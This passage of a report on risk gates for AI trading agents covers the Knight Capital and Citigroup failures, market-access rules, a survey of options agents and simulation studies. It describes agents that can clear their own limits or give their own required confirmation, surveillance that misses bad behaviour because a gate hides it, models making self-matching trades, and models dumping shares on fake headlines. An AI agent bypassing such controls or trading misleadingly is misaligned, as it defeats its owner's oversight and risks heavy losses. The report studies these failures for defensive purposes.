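| Separate service | Those at every broker for which it holds the only trading credentials | Anyone who breaks into the service can trade in every linked account |
| Broker | All those in the customer's accounts there, including ones from the phone app | The broker decides which limits to offer and has no control over other brokers |
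| Exchange | All those that brokers send to that exchange | It doesn't have the user's envelope, and the same share may trade elsewhere |

*Execution Is the New Attack Surface* describes a gate for software that runs on the user's own machine. The gate treats the model's output as untrusted and checks it at the point where the software places or cancels orders or changes positions. It runs as a separate component from the agent, but this helps only if the agent can't edit the gate's files. An agent that can run arbitrary commands should therefore have its own machine or a tightly restricted user account.

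A gate at the broker avoids this problem. According to The Paypers' *Coinbase adds Agent Controls for AI trading*, Coinbase runs its limits on its own servers, so an agent can't bypass them by changing its own software. However, these limits apply to agents' trades, and a cap on the whole account would also have to count the owner's trades.

A broker can protect many customers with one rule. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* found that 136 of 215 open-source options projects name Alpaca, which rejects uncovered options for all customers. These projects can't expose a user to unbounded losses through Alpaca, even if their own code has no checks, but they might if connected to another broker.

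For someone with one broker, the broker is the best place to set basic hard limits because its checks also cover orders placed with forgotten keys or through the phone app. The user can add a separate gate for limits the broker doesn't offer, such as a cap on one company's shares. The two sets of checks don't conflict because an order has to pass both. An exchange is a poor place for personal limits, though its checks can still catch a broker's errors.

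### Several brokers

A user with accounts at several brokers can't rely on any one of them to enforce a limit across all the accounts. Suppose the user wants to hold at most $10,000 of the carmaker's shares and has $6,000 at broker A and $3,000 at broker B. An agent asks broker B to buy another $2,000. Broker B has no record of the shares at broker A, so it correctly calculates a holding of $5,000 from its own records and accepts the order. The user now holds $11,000.

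The user could give each broker part of the cap. If the brokers enforce caps of c₁, c₂ and so on without sharing information, each account may fill to its own cap. The most the user can hold is therefore the sum of the caps, and the total is safe only if

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ ≤ C

where C is the overall cap. With $6,000 for broker A and $4,000 for broker B, the gate at B would correctly reject the $2,000 purchase. But if the user later sold everything at A, broker B would still stop them at $4,000, even though the overall cap allows $10,000. Fixed shares protect the total at the cost of false rejections, and this gets worse as the number of brokers grows.

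A gate above the brokers can make any unused part of the cap available at any broker. It must hold the only trading credentials at each broker, keep a combined record of holdings and open orders, and use one lock across all brokers so that two agents can't claim the same unused amount. Connect Trade already occupies this position technically. It gives agents positions and order updates from all supported brokers in a common format, and apps that use it can require approval for each order or let agents trade automatically. A cap on the total would also have to include orders that customers place directly with their brokers.

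The gate has to track money in transit between brokers. If the user moves $2,000 from broker A to broker B, the money may be missing from both account values for a day. A gate that only adds the two balances would record a $2,000 loss and might stop trading or start selling.

If broker A stops responding, the gate no longer has reliable figures for the total. It should reject new purchases at B as well, unless they would stay within the limits even if every open order at A had filled. Keeping all the credentials in one place also makes a break-in more damaging, so the gate should use keys that can trade but not withdraw money where brokers offer them.

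### A survey of 26 options agents

*Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, which two researchers at Texas A&M University published in October 2026, is the first study of how far real options agents meet these requirements. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects, of which the researchers judged 215 eligible. In an eligible project, a language model makes, proposes or can block an options decision, and there is enough public documentation to assess the project.

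They scored 26 systems in detail, including all eight agent interfaces they found at brokers, both academic systems, and all seven open-source projects with at least 20 GitHub stars (users' bookmarks). They chose the other nine, which are less popular, to cover designs missing from these groups.

The researchers graded each system on 18 safeguards, extending the scheme from FARSIGHT, their earlier audit of academic stock-trading agents. A safeguard gets full marks if something outside the model enforces it, and partial marks if it depends on the model complying, is optional, or can be cleared by the agent itself.

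| Group | Systems | Can place orders | Can trade without required human approval | Can reach unbounded loss | Enforce a pre-trade limit outside the model | Enforce a maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Open source, 20 or more stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Open source, chosen for design | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Academic | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
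| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 | 4 |

Only 10 of the 22 systems with access to trading have a pre-trade limit that the model can't override. The paper reports that the agent can clear or disable the limit in seven more, although the scoring rules also put optional limits in this group. The other five have no pre-trade limit. Only four of the 22 calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before a trade, the check that would catch a put spread without its protective leg.

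The figure of 10 out of 22 overstates how common enforced limits are, because six of the 10 are among the systems chosen for their design. Without that group, only four of 15 (about 27%) enforce a limit. The definition of a limit is also broad enough to include mandatory human approval, which is what Interactive Brokers and TradeStation had when the researchers scored them. A person can still approve an order with an unbounded loss.

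The third broker with full marks is tastytrade. But according to the paper's notes, the agent can clear tastytrade's only order-level gate by itself, which is hard to reconcile with the score. So none of the three is clear evidence of a broker enforcing a numerical limit set by the user.

The paper's notes on individual systems describe several design faults that any developer could make:

- The agent can give the required confirmation itself.
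- The software contains limits on order size, but the code that handles options never calls them.
- A documented setting removes the approval step.
- The limits are stored where the agent can overwrite them.
- The only instruction to ask for confirmation is in the prompt.

The unused size limits illustrate why Anderson required every attempt to go through the monitor. Someone reading the software's feature list would conclude that it had a working gate, and only a test with an options order or a careful reading of that part of the code would show that it didn't.

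Popularity did not predict safety. The two best-protected systems each enforced eight of the 18 safeguards outside the model, but one had three stars on GitHub and the other had none. No broker interface enforced more than three safeguards. None of the 26 systems checked market data against an independent source, so a false price could cause errors in both the agent's decisions and any limit check that relied on the same feed.

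The researchers scored public documents and code at one point in time and did not test running systems. The scores therefore miss any safeguards a broker doesn't publish, and they count documented safeguards even if users have switched them off. The loss figures also assume the most permissive settings and the highest level of options trading the broker allows, so an unbounded loss isn't possible for many customers.

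One person scored 13 of the 26 systems. A language model helped score the other 13 and recheck some of those results, and the paper reports no measure of agreement between independent scorers. The open-source sample is unusual because 129 of the 215 eligible projects appeared in the two weeks around a single hackathon. The researchers found no public report of a loss caused by an autonomous options agent.

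Some of the scores may already be out of date. Interactive Brokers received full marks when clients had to approve every order. For agents that trade without approval, its score would depend on whether the AI Partition's limits apply to every order those agents can send.

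## What do market rules require, and how have gates failed?

Developers of options agents can leave out enforced limits, as many in that survey did, but US and European rules have for years required the brokers that receive agents' orders to check them automatically. Knight Capital and Citigroup both had such checks, yet each still made more than a billion dollars of trades by mistake.

### The US Market Access Rule

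The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main US securities regulator, adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. The rule covers brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that give their customers this access (SEC, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), requires these firms to have financial controls "reasonably designed" to reject three kinds of orders:

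- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a pre-set credit or capital threshold
- orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, either one at a time or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates

Market rules require a broker to set an aggregate cap in advance and, where appropriate, narrower thresholds for particular sectors or securities. The broker must also have controls for legal requirements, such as blocking customers from securities they aren't allowed to trade.

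The controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A broker can hand some legal checks to a customer only if that customer is also a registered broker or dealer and is better placed to carry them out. It can't hand over the financial checks. Brokers may use risk tools from independent companies, according to the National Law Review's summary of answers SEC staff gave in April 2014. A broker could therefore run another company's gate, but an ordinary customer's own gate can't replace the broker's checks, even if it is stricter.

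At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for this certification.

### Europe's pre-trade controls and kill function

The EU's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6. It applies to investment firms that use algorithmic trading, and it is more specific than the US rule about which checks a firm needs. The UK kept a copy after leaving the EU.

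| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | EU RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | Pre-set credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker | Market and credit limits based on the firm's capital, strategy and risk tolerance |
| Single orders | Price and size checks | Price limits, and maximum values and volumes |
| Repeated orders | Checks for duplicates and for errors over a short period | A cap on messages, and a limit on how often a strategy can run |
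| Emergencies | No kill function in the text | Immediate cancellation of any or all open orders |
| Overrides | No procedure in the text | One trade at a time, in exceptional cases, with approval from outside the trading desk |

The limit on how often a strategy can run is useful because it doesn't depend on a price or risk estimate. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on. This could stop an agent that keeps buying and selling the same $2,000 of shares, even if each trade passes every other check.

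RTS 6 also requires firms to count every order toward their limits as soon as they send it. This prevents the earlier error of ignoring model A's open order.

Article 12 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel its open orders on one trading venue or all of them. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order, so it can cancel one agent's orders without affecting anyone else's. Cancelling open orders doesn't sell what the account already holds. Article 12 gives this power to the firm and doesn't require it to offer customers a kill function of their own.

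### Whose limits the rules protect

The US rule limits "the financial exposure of the broker or dealer", and RTS 6 requires a firm to block orders that could compromise its own risk thresholds. Neither rule requires a broker to enforce a customer's own risk limits.

A broker can therefore comply with either rule and still accept an order like the first carmaker purchase, which broke only the customer's own $5,000 cap. The broker could use the thresholds for single securities to enforce that cap, but the US rule lets the broker choose those thresholds. Any limits a broker lets customers set for themselves are a product feature, which it may be able to change or withdraw.

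### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost over $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how it happened.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones for exchanges and other venues. The router still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. When Power Peg was in use, a counter stopped it once the customer's order had filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the code without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

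In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers so customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange program. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to update one server, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting reached that server on 1 August, it ran Power Peg without the counter and kept sending orders after the customers' orders had filled.

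The faulty code turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million executions in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. It had several controls that might have caught this:

| Control | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|
| Checks before orders reached the router | The customers' orders were fine, and the fault came later |
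| A limit on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It didn't apply to orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, such as these 212 |
| Position limits for some trading groups | They didn't count open orders, and Knight had no automatic limit for the whole firm |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the positions built up | Nothing connected it to the software that sent orders |
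| A screen that displayed positions | It worked only after trades, didn't display the limits and gave no automatic alerts |

The $2 million limit is the clearest example of a limit that was not linked to an automatic check. Knight's long and short positions came to about $6.65 billion, or nearly $2.5 million for each second of the 45 minutes. At that average pace, an automatic check would have triggered within the first second. A firm-wide limit would have been higher, but even a $100 million limit, automatically enforced, would have stopped the orders in under a minute.

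A cap on the size of each order would have done little, because the average execution was about 100 shares. Net exposure would also have been a misleading measure to cap, because the long and short positions nearly offset each other, leaving a net of about $350 million, roughly 5% of their combined value.

Another part of Knight's system had correctly recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but it didn't pass this to the router. The SEC noted that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A user's gate could fail in the same way if other software splits or resends orders after the gate approves them. The final check therefore has to come after any step that can create or change an order.

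Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. They made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

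Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. A sensible procedure for a user's gate is to stop all new orders first and then look for the cause. The user should decide in advance what triggers the stop, such as holdings that don't match the gate's record.

Knight had a warning before its $460 million loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether other systems could make similar errors. When Knight first assessed its compliance with the Market Access Rule, it mainly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked. A review like this can't find a missing control. To find one, users can ask how each part of the system could fail, then check which limit would stop the resulting orders.

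In the first case under the Market Access Rule, Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). The SEC found that Knight had been violating the rule since at least July 2011, more than a year before the loss, so a firm can break the rule without any order going wrong.

### Citigroup, May 2022

Unlike Knight's account limit, Citigroup's hard limits were connected to its order system, and they worked as configured. But none covered the total value of an order made up of many stocks.

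The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes an error at Citigroup's London business on 2 May 2022. A trader who wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the basket came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field that should have displayed the basket's value. To calculate it, the software needed the index's previous-day price, but the data feed was unavailable, so it used −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. Other fields displayed the correct value, but the trader didn't check them.

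If the software had failed closed, it would have stopped here and alerted the trader that it had no price. Even a check that prices were above zero would have caught the −1.

The order system then checked the basket against its limits. The table shows what happened to the orders after that, using the FCA's figures, which don't add up exactly.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entered by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
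| Stopped by hard limits | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system, because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the orders. The trading algorithm was spreading the sales over the whole day, which helped limit the total. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

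The hard limits blocked any order for more than $2 billion or 200 million shares of a single stock. The dollar limit alone would have allowed a basket of 349 stocks worth up to $698 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard limit on the value of a whole basket in 2013, and by 2022 that limit was $4 billion. According to the FCA, a similar limit in London would have prevented the incident.

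A $4 billion cap catches only extreme errors. If the trader had entered ten times the intended amount, the $580 million basket would have passed. A user's gate has the same problem if its caps are far above the user's normal trades, so it also needs a lower soft limit.

The two hard limits also removed 58 stocks from the basket and let the rest through. The trader had chosen the basket to hedge a position in an index, and without those stocks it no longer matched the index. If one part of a linked order breaks a hard limit, the gate should reject the whole order.

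Citigroup's limits also depended on the route an order took. Orders the desk sent straight to exchanges had a hard limit of 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but orders sent through the trading algorithms didn't. The FCA concluded that this limit would also have cancelled every order in the basket if it had applied to them. Checking every order isn't enough if the check is weaker on one route than on another.

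### Citigroup's warnings and overrides

The order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of large UK financial firms, 65 were hard blocks. The other 646 were soft limits, and the trader overrode them all with one click without reading the full list.

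The most useful warning came from the $100 million soft limit on the whole basket. It triggered, but because of the missing price data, it displayed only a message that the total couldn't be found. A second window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

A single warning with the total at the top would have been easier to notice than 711 separate ones, but the second window shows that even a correct total isn't enough if the user can dismiss it with one click. Instead, the user could be asked to type the intended value of the trade, and the gate could compare it with its own calculation. The trader would presumably have typed $58 million, and the gate would have found the mismatch.

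Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved too far from its level when the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were volatile at the start of the pandemic, and didn't review it again until after the incident. The control suspended only eight orders. If a user loosens a limit for a temporary reason, the change should expire on a set date unless the user renews it.

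Two monitoring teams also failed to stop the sales. One was covering for colleagues on leave and didn't act on 284 alerts about large orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team raised the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader found the mistake after noticing that the risk system showed a large and growing short position when it should have shown a long one.

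The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following orders through all of them. Sending a test order with no price data through the whole process might have revealed both the −1 and the empty warning. Users can test their own gates this way, with a simulated account and deliberately faulty data.

An earlier incident at Citigroup shows how rejected orders can cause losses. In May 2018, to carry out a client's transfer of shares to the bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase and resent it in two parts, one of which, for 2 million shares, reached the exchange in time. With no matching sale, this purchase pushed up the price, and the bank lost $2.7 million when the price fell back. A gate should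 therefore record which orders belong together, so that nobody resends one without the other.

In May 2024, the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup had added the $4 billion limit in London, cut the limit for each stock to $250 million and returned the price control to 5%.

### How the rules apply to AI agents

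The US rule's financial checks apply to a customer's orders whether a person or a model wrote them, so a broker with market access can't skip them for an AI agent's orders. It is less clear what else a broker must do when a customer lets a model make the trading decisions. FINRA's 2026 report offers advice on this but creates no new rules.

The most detailed guidance in Europe is the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) published in February 2026. ESMA coordinates the EU's national market regulators. The briefing isn't binding, but regulators can use it when they inspect firms.

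ESMA considers trading algorithmic if software sets the price, quantity or timing of an order, even if a person approves the order before it goes out. Human approval therefore doesn't exempt a firm from the required checks. A firm that uses another company's algorithm remains fully responsible for compliance.

ESMA's briefing addresses several of the faults in Citigroup's system. A limit that a trader or trading desk can override doesn't count as a hard block. Traders also shouldn't be able to get around a hard block by splitting an order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft limit require an active step, such as re-entering the order's details.

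ESMA also says that firms should consider retesting an algorithm after retraining its machine-learning model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A broker would find it hard to know when to retest a model that a customer connects, because the model's developer could change it without telling the broker.

When one company's algorithm produces an order and another company executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for the checks. The same might apply to an EU broker executing orders from a retail customer's AI agent, but this is uncertain because ESMA's briefing is about trading between professional firms. Even if it does apply, the broker wouldn't have to enforce the customer's own risk limits.

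The SEC appears to prefer working within existing rules. Its chair, Paul Atkins, has argued that AI doesn't need an entirely new regulatory regime, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*. He thinks the new element is how fast AI errors could spread through the financial system. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (Atkins, 2026), he praised the SEC's flexible treatment of electronic trading in the late 1990s as an example of how to handle new technology.

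Seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked for more specific answers in a letter to Atkins on 23 June (Foster and Sherman, 2026). Their 13 questions included whether the SEC had required or recommended limits on agents' funding, positions and order sizes. They also asked whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses an outside agent, and what liability the agent's developer has.

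The members wanted answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai reported on 13 August that it could find no public reply (*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, 2026).

The letter also raises a risk that personal limits can't control. If many agents learn from similar data, they may all buy or sell at once and make prices more volatile. For example, 100,000 agents could each sell $2,000 of the same stock within their users' limits, for a total of $200 million. Each user's gate has information only about that user's orders, so only brokers, exchanges or regulators could detect the pattern.

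### Who pays for an agent's mistake

Knight and Citigroup paid for their own errors. A retail customer whose agent makes a similar mistake may have to pay for it, even if the model's developer or the broker could have prevented it. Robinhood's terms put the risk of an agent's orders on the customer. Other brokers may divide the risk differently, so customers should check the terms before connecting an agent.

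Foster and Sherman argue that disclaimers about outside agents leave it unclear how brokers, AI developers and customers share legal responsibility. A disclaimer may determine whether the broker or the customer bears a loss, but it doesn't remove the broker's duties under the Market Access Rule. Those duties exist to limit the broker's exposure, so they may not help the customer recover money.

The broker's account structure can protect customers more directly. Robinhood has agents trade from a separate account, which Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) also describes. If the agent buys shares without borrowing, the customer can lose no more than the money deposited in that account, whoever is legally responsible for the loss.

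In a dispute, the gate's log can help show what went wrong. Suppose an agent buys $8,000 of a stock that the user capped at $5,000. If the log has no record of the order, it probably reached the broker by another route. If the gate approved $800 and the broker received an order for $8,000, something changed the order after the check. If the gate approved the full $8,000, the fault lies in the gate, its data or the limits it was using. The user should keep a copy of the log where the agent can't edit it.

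## What does a gate prevent, and what does it cost?

After a loss, the gate's log can help the user find the check that failed. But someone choosing limits needs to know beforehand how many harmful orders a gate will stop and how many useful ones it will block. The losses at Knight and Citigroup don't show this, because nobody can rerun those mornings with different limits. Researchers can estimate both numbers with simulations, and they published several such simulations in 2026.

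### Claude as a market maker

Nandi and colleagues built TradeGauntlet to compare gates under the same conditions. Their simulated market has one instrument and an order book, which lists every open offer to buy or sell. The software generates the outside price movements before a session starts, so a model behind a gate faces the same movements as one without a gate.

Claude Haiku 5.5 traded in 1,440 sessions and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 240. In half of them, the model had to buy 40 lots (the simulator's unit of quantity) cheaply. In the other half it was a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and to sell at the same time and earns the gap between the two prices. Nandi and colleagues compared three conditions:

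- no gate, apart from a limit of 100 lots on the worst-case position, which applied in every session
- a per-order gate, which also rejected very large orders, orders at a third price on the same side of the book, and orders that would trade against the account's own open orders
- an aggregate gate, which added a cap on the total of open orders on each side, set at twice what other traders were offering at the best price, or about 20 lots

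Sonnet ran in only two conditions, with no gate and with the aggregate gate. In half of the sessions, the prompt included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

Surveillance software then searched the orders for four suspicious patterns and found only one, the self-match, in which an account trades with itself. For example, suppose a market maker has an open order to sell at $101. The price rises, and the market maker offers to buy at $101 without first cancelling the sell order. The account ends up with the same holdings, but it has paid fees and made the market look busier than it is.

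Every self-match came from the market-making sessions. In the table, "fills" means the average number of lots per session that the model both bought and sold.

| Model and prompt | Sessions with a self-match, no gate | Sessions with a self-match, aggregate gate | Fills, no gate | Fills, aggregate gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | 10 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 22.9 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 20.4 | 18.7 |
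| Haiku, task only | 2 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 13.3 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | 1 of 120 | 0 of 120 | 10.9 | 10.5 |

The aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's fills by 3.2 lots per session, or about 15% (95% interval 1.9 to 4.3). Haiku's fills hardly changed. Sonnet traded more than Haiku and tended to quote at several prices at once, which the gate restricts. Of Sonnet's 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on price levels, 16 from the rule against self-matches and only 9 from the aggregate cap.

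The rule against self-matches alone would have removed every alarm in this experiment, probably with much smaller drawbacks, but Nandi and colleagues didn't test it on its own. The other rules guard against behaviour that neither model showed here, so Sonnet bore their drawbacks without needing their protection in these sessions.

In the buying task, neither model triggered an alarm, with or without a gate. Haiku bought only about 60% of its 40 lots, and the aggregate cap lowered that share by 5 percentage points (0.5 to 10).

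The reminder affected the two models differently, and a user would have needed to test them to find out how. Without a gate, it cut Sonnet's sessions with a self-match from 10 to 2, with no detectable loss of fills. Haiku had almost no self-matches to prevent, yet the reminder reduced its fills by 2.8 lots per session (2.0 to 3.7), about a fifth. Haiku also made more formatting errors with the reminder, and 45 of its 360 market-making sessions contained a reply the software couldn't parse, compared with 4 of 360 without it.

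These are small numbers from two models made by one company, with one wording of the reminder. Sonnet's 30 sessions in each row also share 15 price paths. Even the "no gate" sessions had a position limit, so the experiment measures only what rules about order conduct add to such a limit, not what an account gains from the limit itself.

### Why zero alarms can mean nothing

The zeros in the table are not evidence of good behaviour. Nandi and colleagues explain why in their first formal observation.

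Suppose surveillance raises an alarm when an account's open buy orders total 30 lots or more, and the gate rejects any order that would take the total above 20. The account has 15 lots open. The model proposes buying another 15, and the gate rejects the order. The model then proposes 5 lots, which passes and brings the total to 20. The total falls when orders fill or the model cancels them, and every new order is checked against the same cap, so no sequence of proposals can bring the total to 30.

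The alarm will therefore never go off, even for a model that tries to break the rule every minute. The same is true whenever the gate's cap is below the alarm level, as in TradeGauntlet, where the cap was two times the quantity on offer at the best price and the alarm level was three times.

The same is true of self-matches, because the gates reject the orders that would cause the alarm. Sonnet's clean record behind the gate shows only that the gate worked. The 16 rejections suggest that Sonnet hadn't learned to avoid self-matches.

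Users should count a model's rejected proposals when judging it, which is another reason for the gate to log them. An agent that triggers twenty rejections a day may look harmless while the gate blocks its trades, but some of those trades could execute if its owner connects it to an account with looser limits. A drop in alarms after the owner installs a gate also isn't evidence that the surveillance software is good or bad, since the software no longer receives the orders it was meant to catch.

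Sequences of orders that stay within every limit can still harm other traders or the market. Finding them requires surveillance, which makes its own errors. Nandi and colleagues trained a detector that caught all the harmful sequences in their test but also flagged 15 of 100 sessions in which a scripted market maker was trading legitimately.

### The cost of a tighter cap

Nandi and colleagues tested caps of 20 and 10 lots on five simple trading programs with legitimate tasks. The table shows the change from trading without a gate.

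| Trading program | Cap of 20 lots | Cap of 10 lots |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer following a schedule | Almost no change | Fills 20 percentage points less of its order |
| Buyer using 10-lot slices | Almost no change | Fills 8 percentage points less of its order |
| Small market maker | No effect | No effect |
| Large market maker | Trades slightly more | Loses almost all its volume |
| Patient market maker | Loses 31% of its volume | Loses almost all its volume |

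The cost of a cap can jump when the cap falls below a trader's usual order size. The large market maker quotes 12 lots at a time, so a cap of 20 barely affects it, while a cap of 10 rejects every quote of its normal size and wipes out its profit. A user tightening a limit should therefore compare it with their usual trade size, because a small change near that size can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

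However, lower trading volume doesn't always reduce profit. The patient market maker traded 31% less under the looser cap and held a smaller position on average. Its profit didn't detectably change, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a moderate gain or loss. If the user wanted to limit risk, a gate that blocks some of these trades may be working as intended.

Rejection counts can also be a misleading measure of how much trading each rule prevents. The gate had a throttle that blocked new orders once an account's cancellations exceeded 90% of its accepted orders over the past half hour. In one set of sessions, the large market maker received about 20 rejections from the size cap and 7 from the throttle. But in a separate comparison, switching off only the throttle raised its volume from 50.9 lots to 59.1, almost the 59.5 it traded without a gate. The throttle therefore caused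 most of the lost volume, despite producing fewer rejections. Likewise, the 63 rejections from Sonnet's limit on price levels don't prove that this limit caused 63/89 of its lost fills.

The measured loss also depended on the length of the test. With the throttle on, the large market maker lost 14% of its volume in 12-minute sessions and 75% in one-hour sessions. The throttle repeatedly blocked it and let it resume, a cycle that a 12-minute session is too short to show. Each figure comes from only ten runs, but the problem applies to any limit that counts activity over time. A test of a 24-hour volume cap, for example, needs to run for several days.

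### Delay and false rejections

Every check takes time, and some checks stop trades the user wanted. Xia and colleagues ask researchers to publish the delay they allow for each automatic risk control and how often it triggers by mistake.

*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives figures for what a general-purpose gate prevents and for its drawbacks. The gate, Aegis, intercepts an agent's calls to outside software, such as database queries and web requests. It extracts the text from each call, compares it with 22 patterns associated with attacks and other risks, and applies any policies the owner has set. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review.

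Across 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was at most 23 milliseconds for about 99% of them. A language model takes far longer to reach a decision, between 1 and 30 seconds according to Yuan and colleagues. A trading gate that took 8.3 milliseconds per proposal and checked them one at a time could handle about 120 a second, far more than a few agents on one account should need.

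Aegis ran on a local machine and checked no trades. The measurement excludes the time a trading gate may need to fetch a fresh price, load the account's open orders and wait for a lock. Human approval is much slower. Aegis pauses the agent for up to five minutes when it holds a call for review.

Aegis also wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. With so few errors, the true rate for similar calls could plausibly be between about 0.4% and 2.6%. All six were ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a known attack. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in the same evaluation, but Yuan and colleagues chose them from known techniques, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones.

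Aegis's 1.2% false-rejection rate doesn't apply to a trading gate, because the errors have different causes. Aegis errs when a text's form is a misleading sign of whether it is dangerous. A gate that adds up dollars and compares the total with a cap blocks wanted trades when its data are old, its worst-case estimate is too cautious, or the user has chosen the wrong cap. Two people running the same software could therefore have very different false-rejection rates.

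The harm from a false rejection also varies, since a purchase can often wait an hour but a sale in a falling market may not be able to. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a personal trading agent whose gate never applies its value caps to an order that closes an option position, because a gate that keeps the user from closing a position is itself dangerous. This exemption is safer for that agent than for many others because it can only buy options, so closing one can't leave a sold option unprotected.

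### A false headline and 400 agents

The trades in these tests were ordinary. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, studied what happens when many agents react to the same false news.

The first experiment measured how the language models gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash trade. Each model held 300 shares of a large company and received recent prices. In half the cases it also received a made-up, unsourced headline stating that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Nearly every sale was of all 300 shares.

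The models also traded on versions of real hoaxes. In 2000, a fake press release cut the technology company Emulex's market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave the models a version with a different company's name, all three sold every time. They also tried a false tweet that hackers posted from the Associated Press account in 2013. When the tweet named Barack Obama, Gemini sold in 28% of cases, and it identified the hoax in most of its other replies. When the tweet said "the President" instead, Gemini sold in 96% of cases. Gemini seems to have matched the tweet to the old hoax rather than evaluated the claim itself.

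Each of these sales could pass an ordinary gate because the account owns the shares, the price is close to the market, and the sale lowers exposure. A gate that exempts trades that reduce risk would be especially likely to let them through.

Wang and Saxena then put up to 800 agents into a simulated market for a stock worth $100. The agents followed the measured behaviour of the models, held 300 shares each and made a decision every four minutes. That interval matches TradingAgents, a popular open-source system, which took more than four minutes per decision in their tests. Other traders bought when the price fell below $100, but could buy only a limited number of shares at a time.

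With no agents in the market, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the price crashed, meaning it fell by at least 5%, in 2% of runs. With 200 agents, it crashed in 92% of runs, and with 300 or more, it crashed in every run, whichever model the agents followed. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average before recovering, and the agents' investors ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares.

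The crashes depend partly on the setup. All the agents run on a four-minute cycle, so their sales arrive within the same four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, although 600 still did so in 97%. The market is also thin enough that selling about $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, so crashing a large company's stock would take many more agents.

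### Which control stopped the crash

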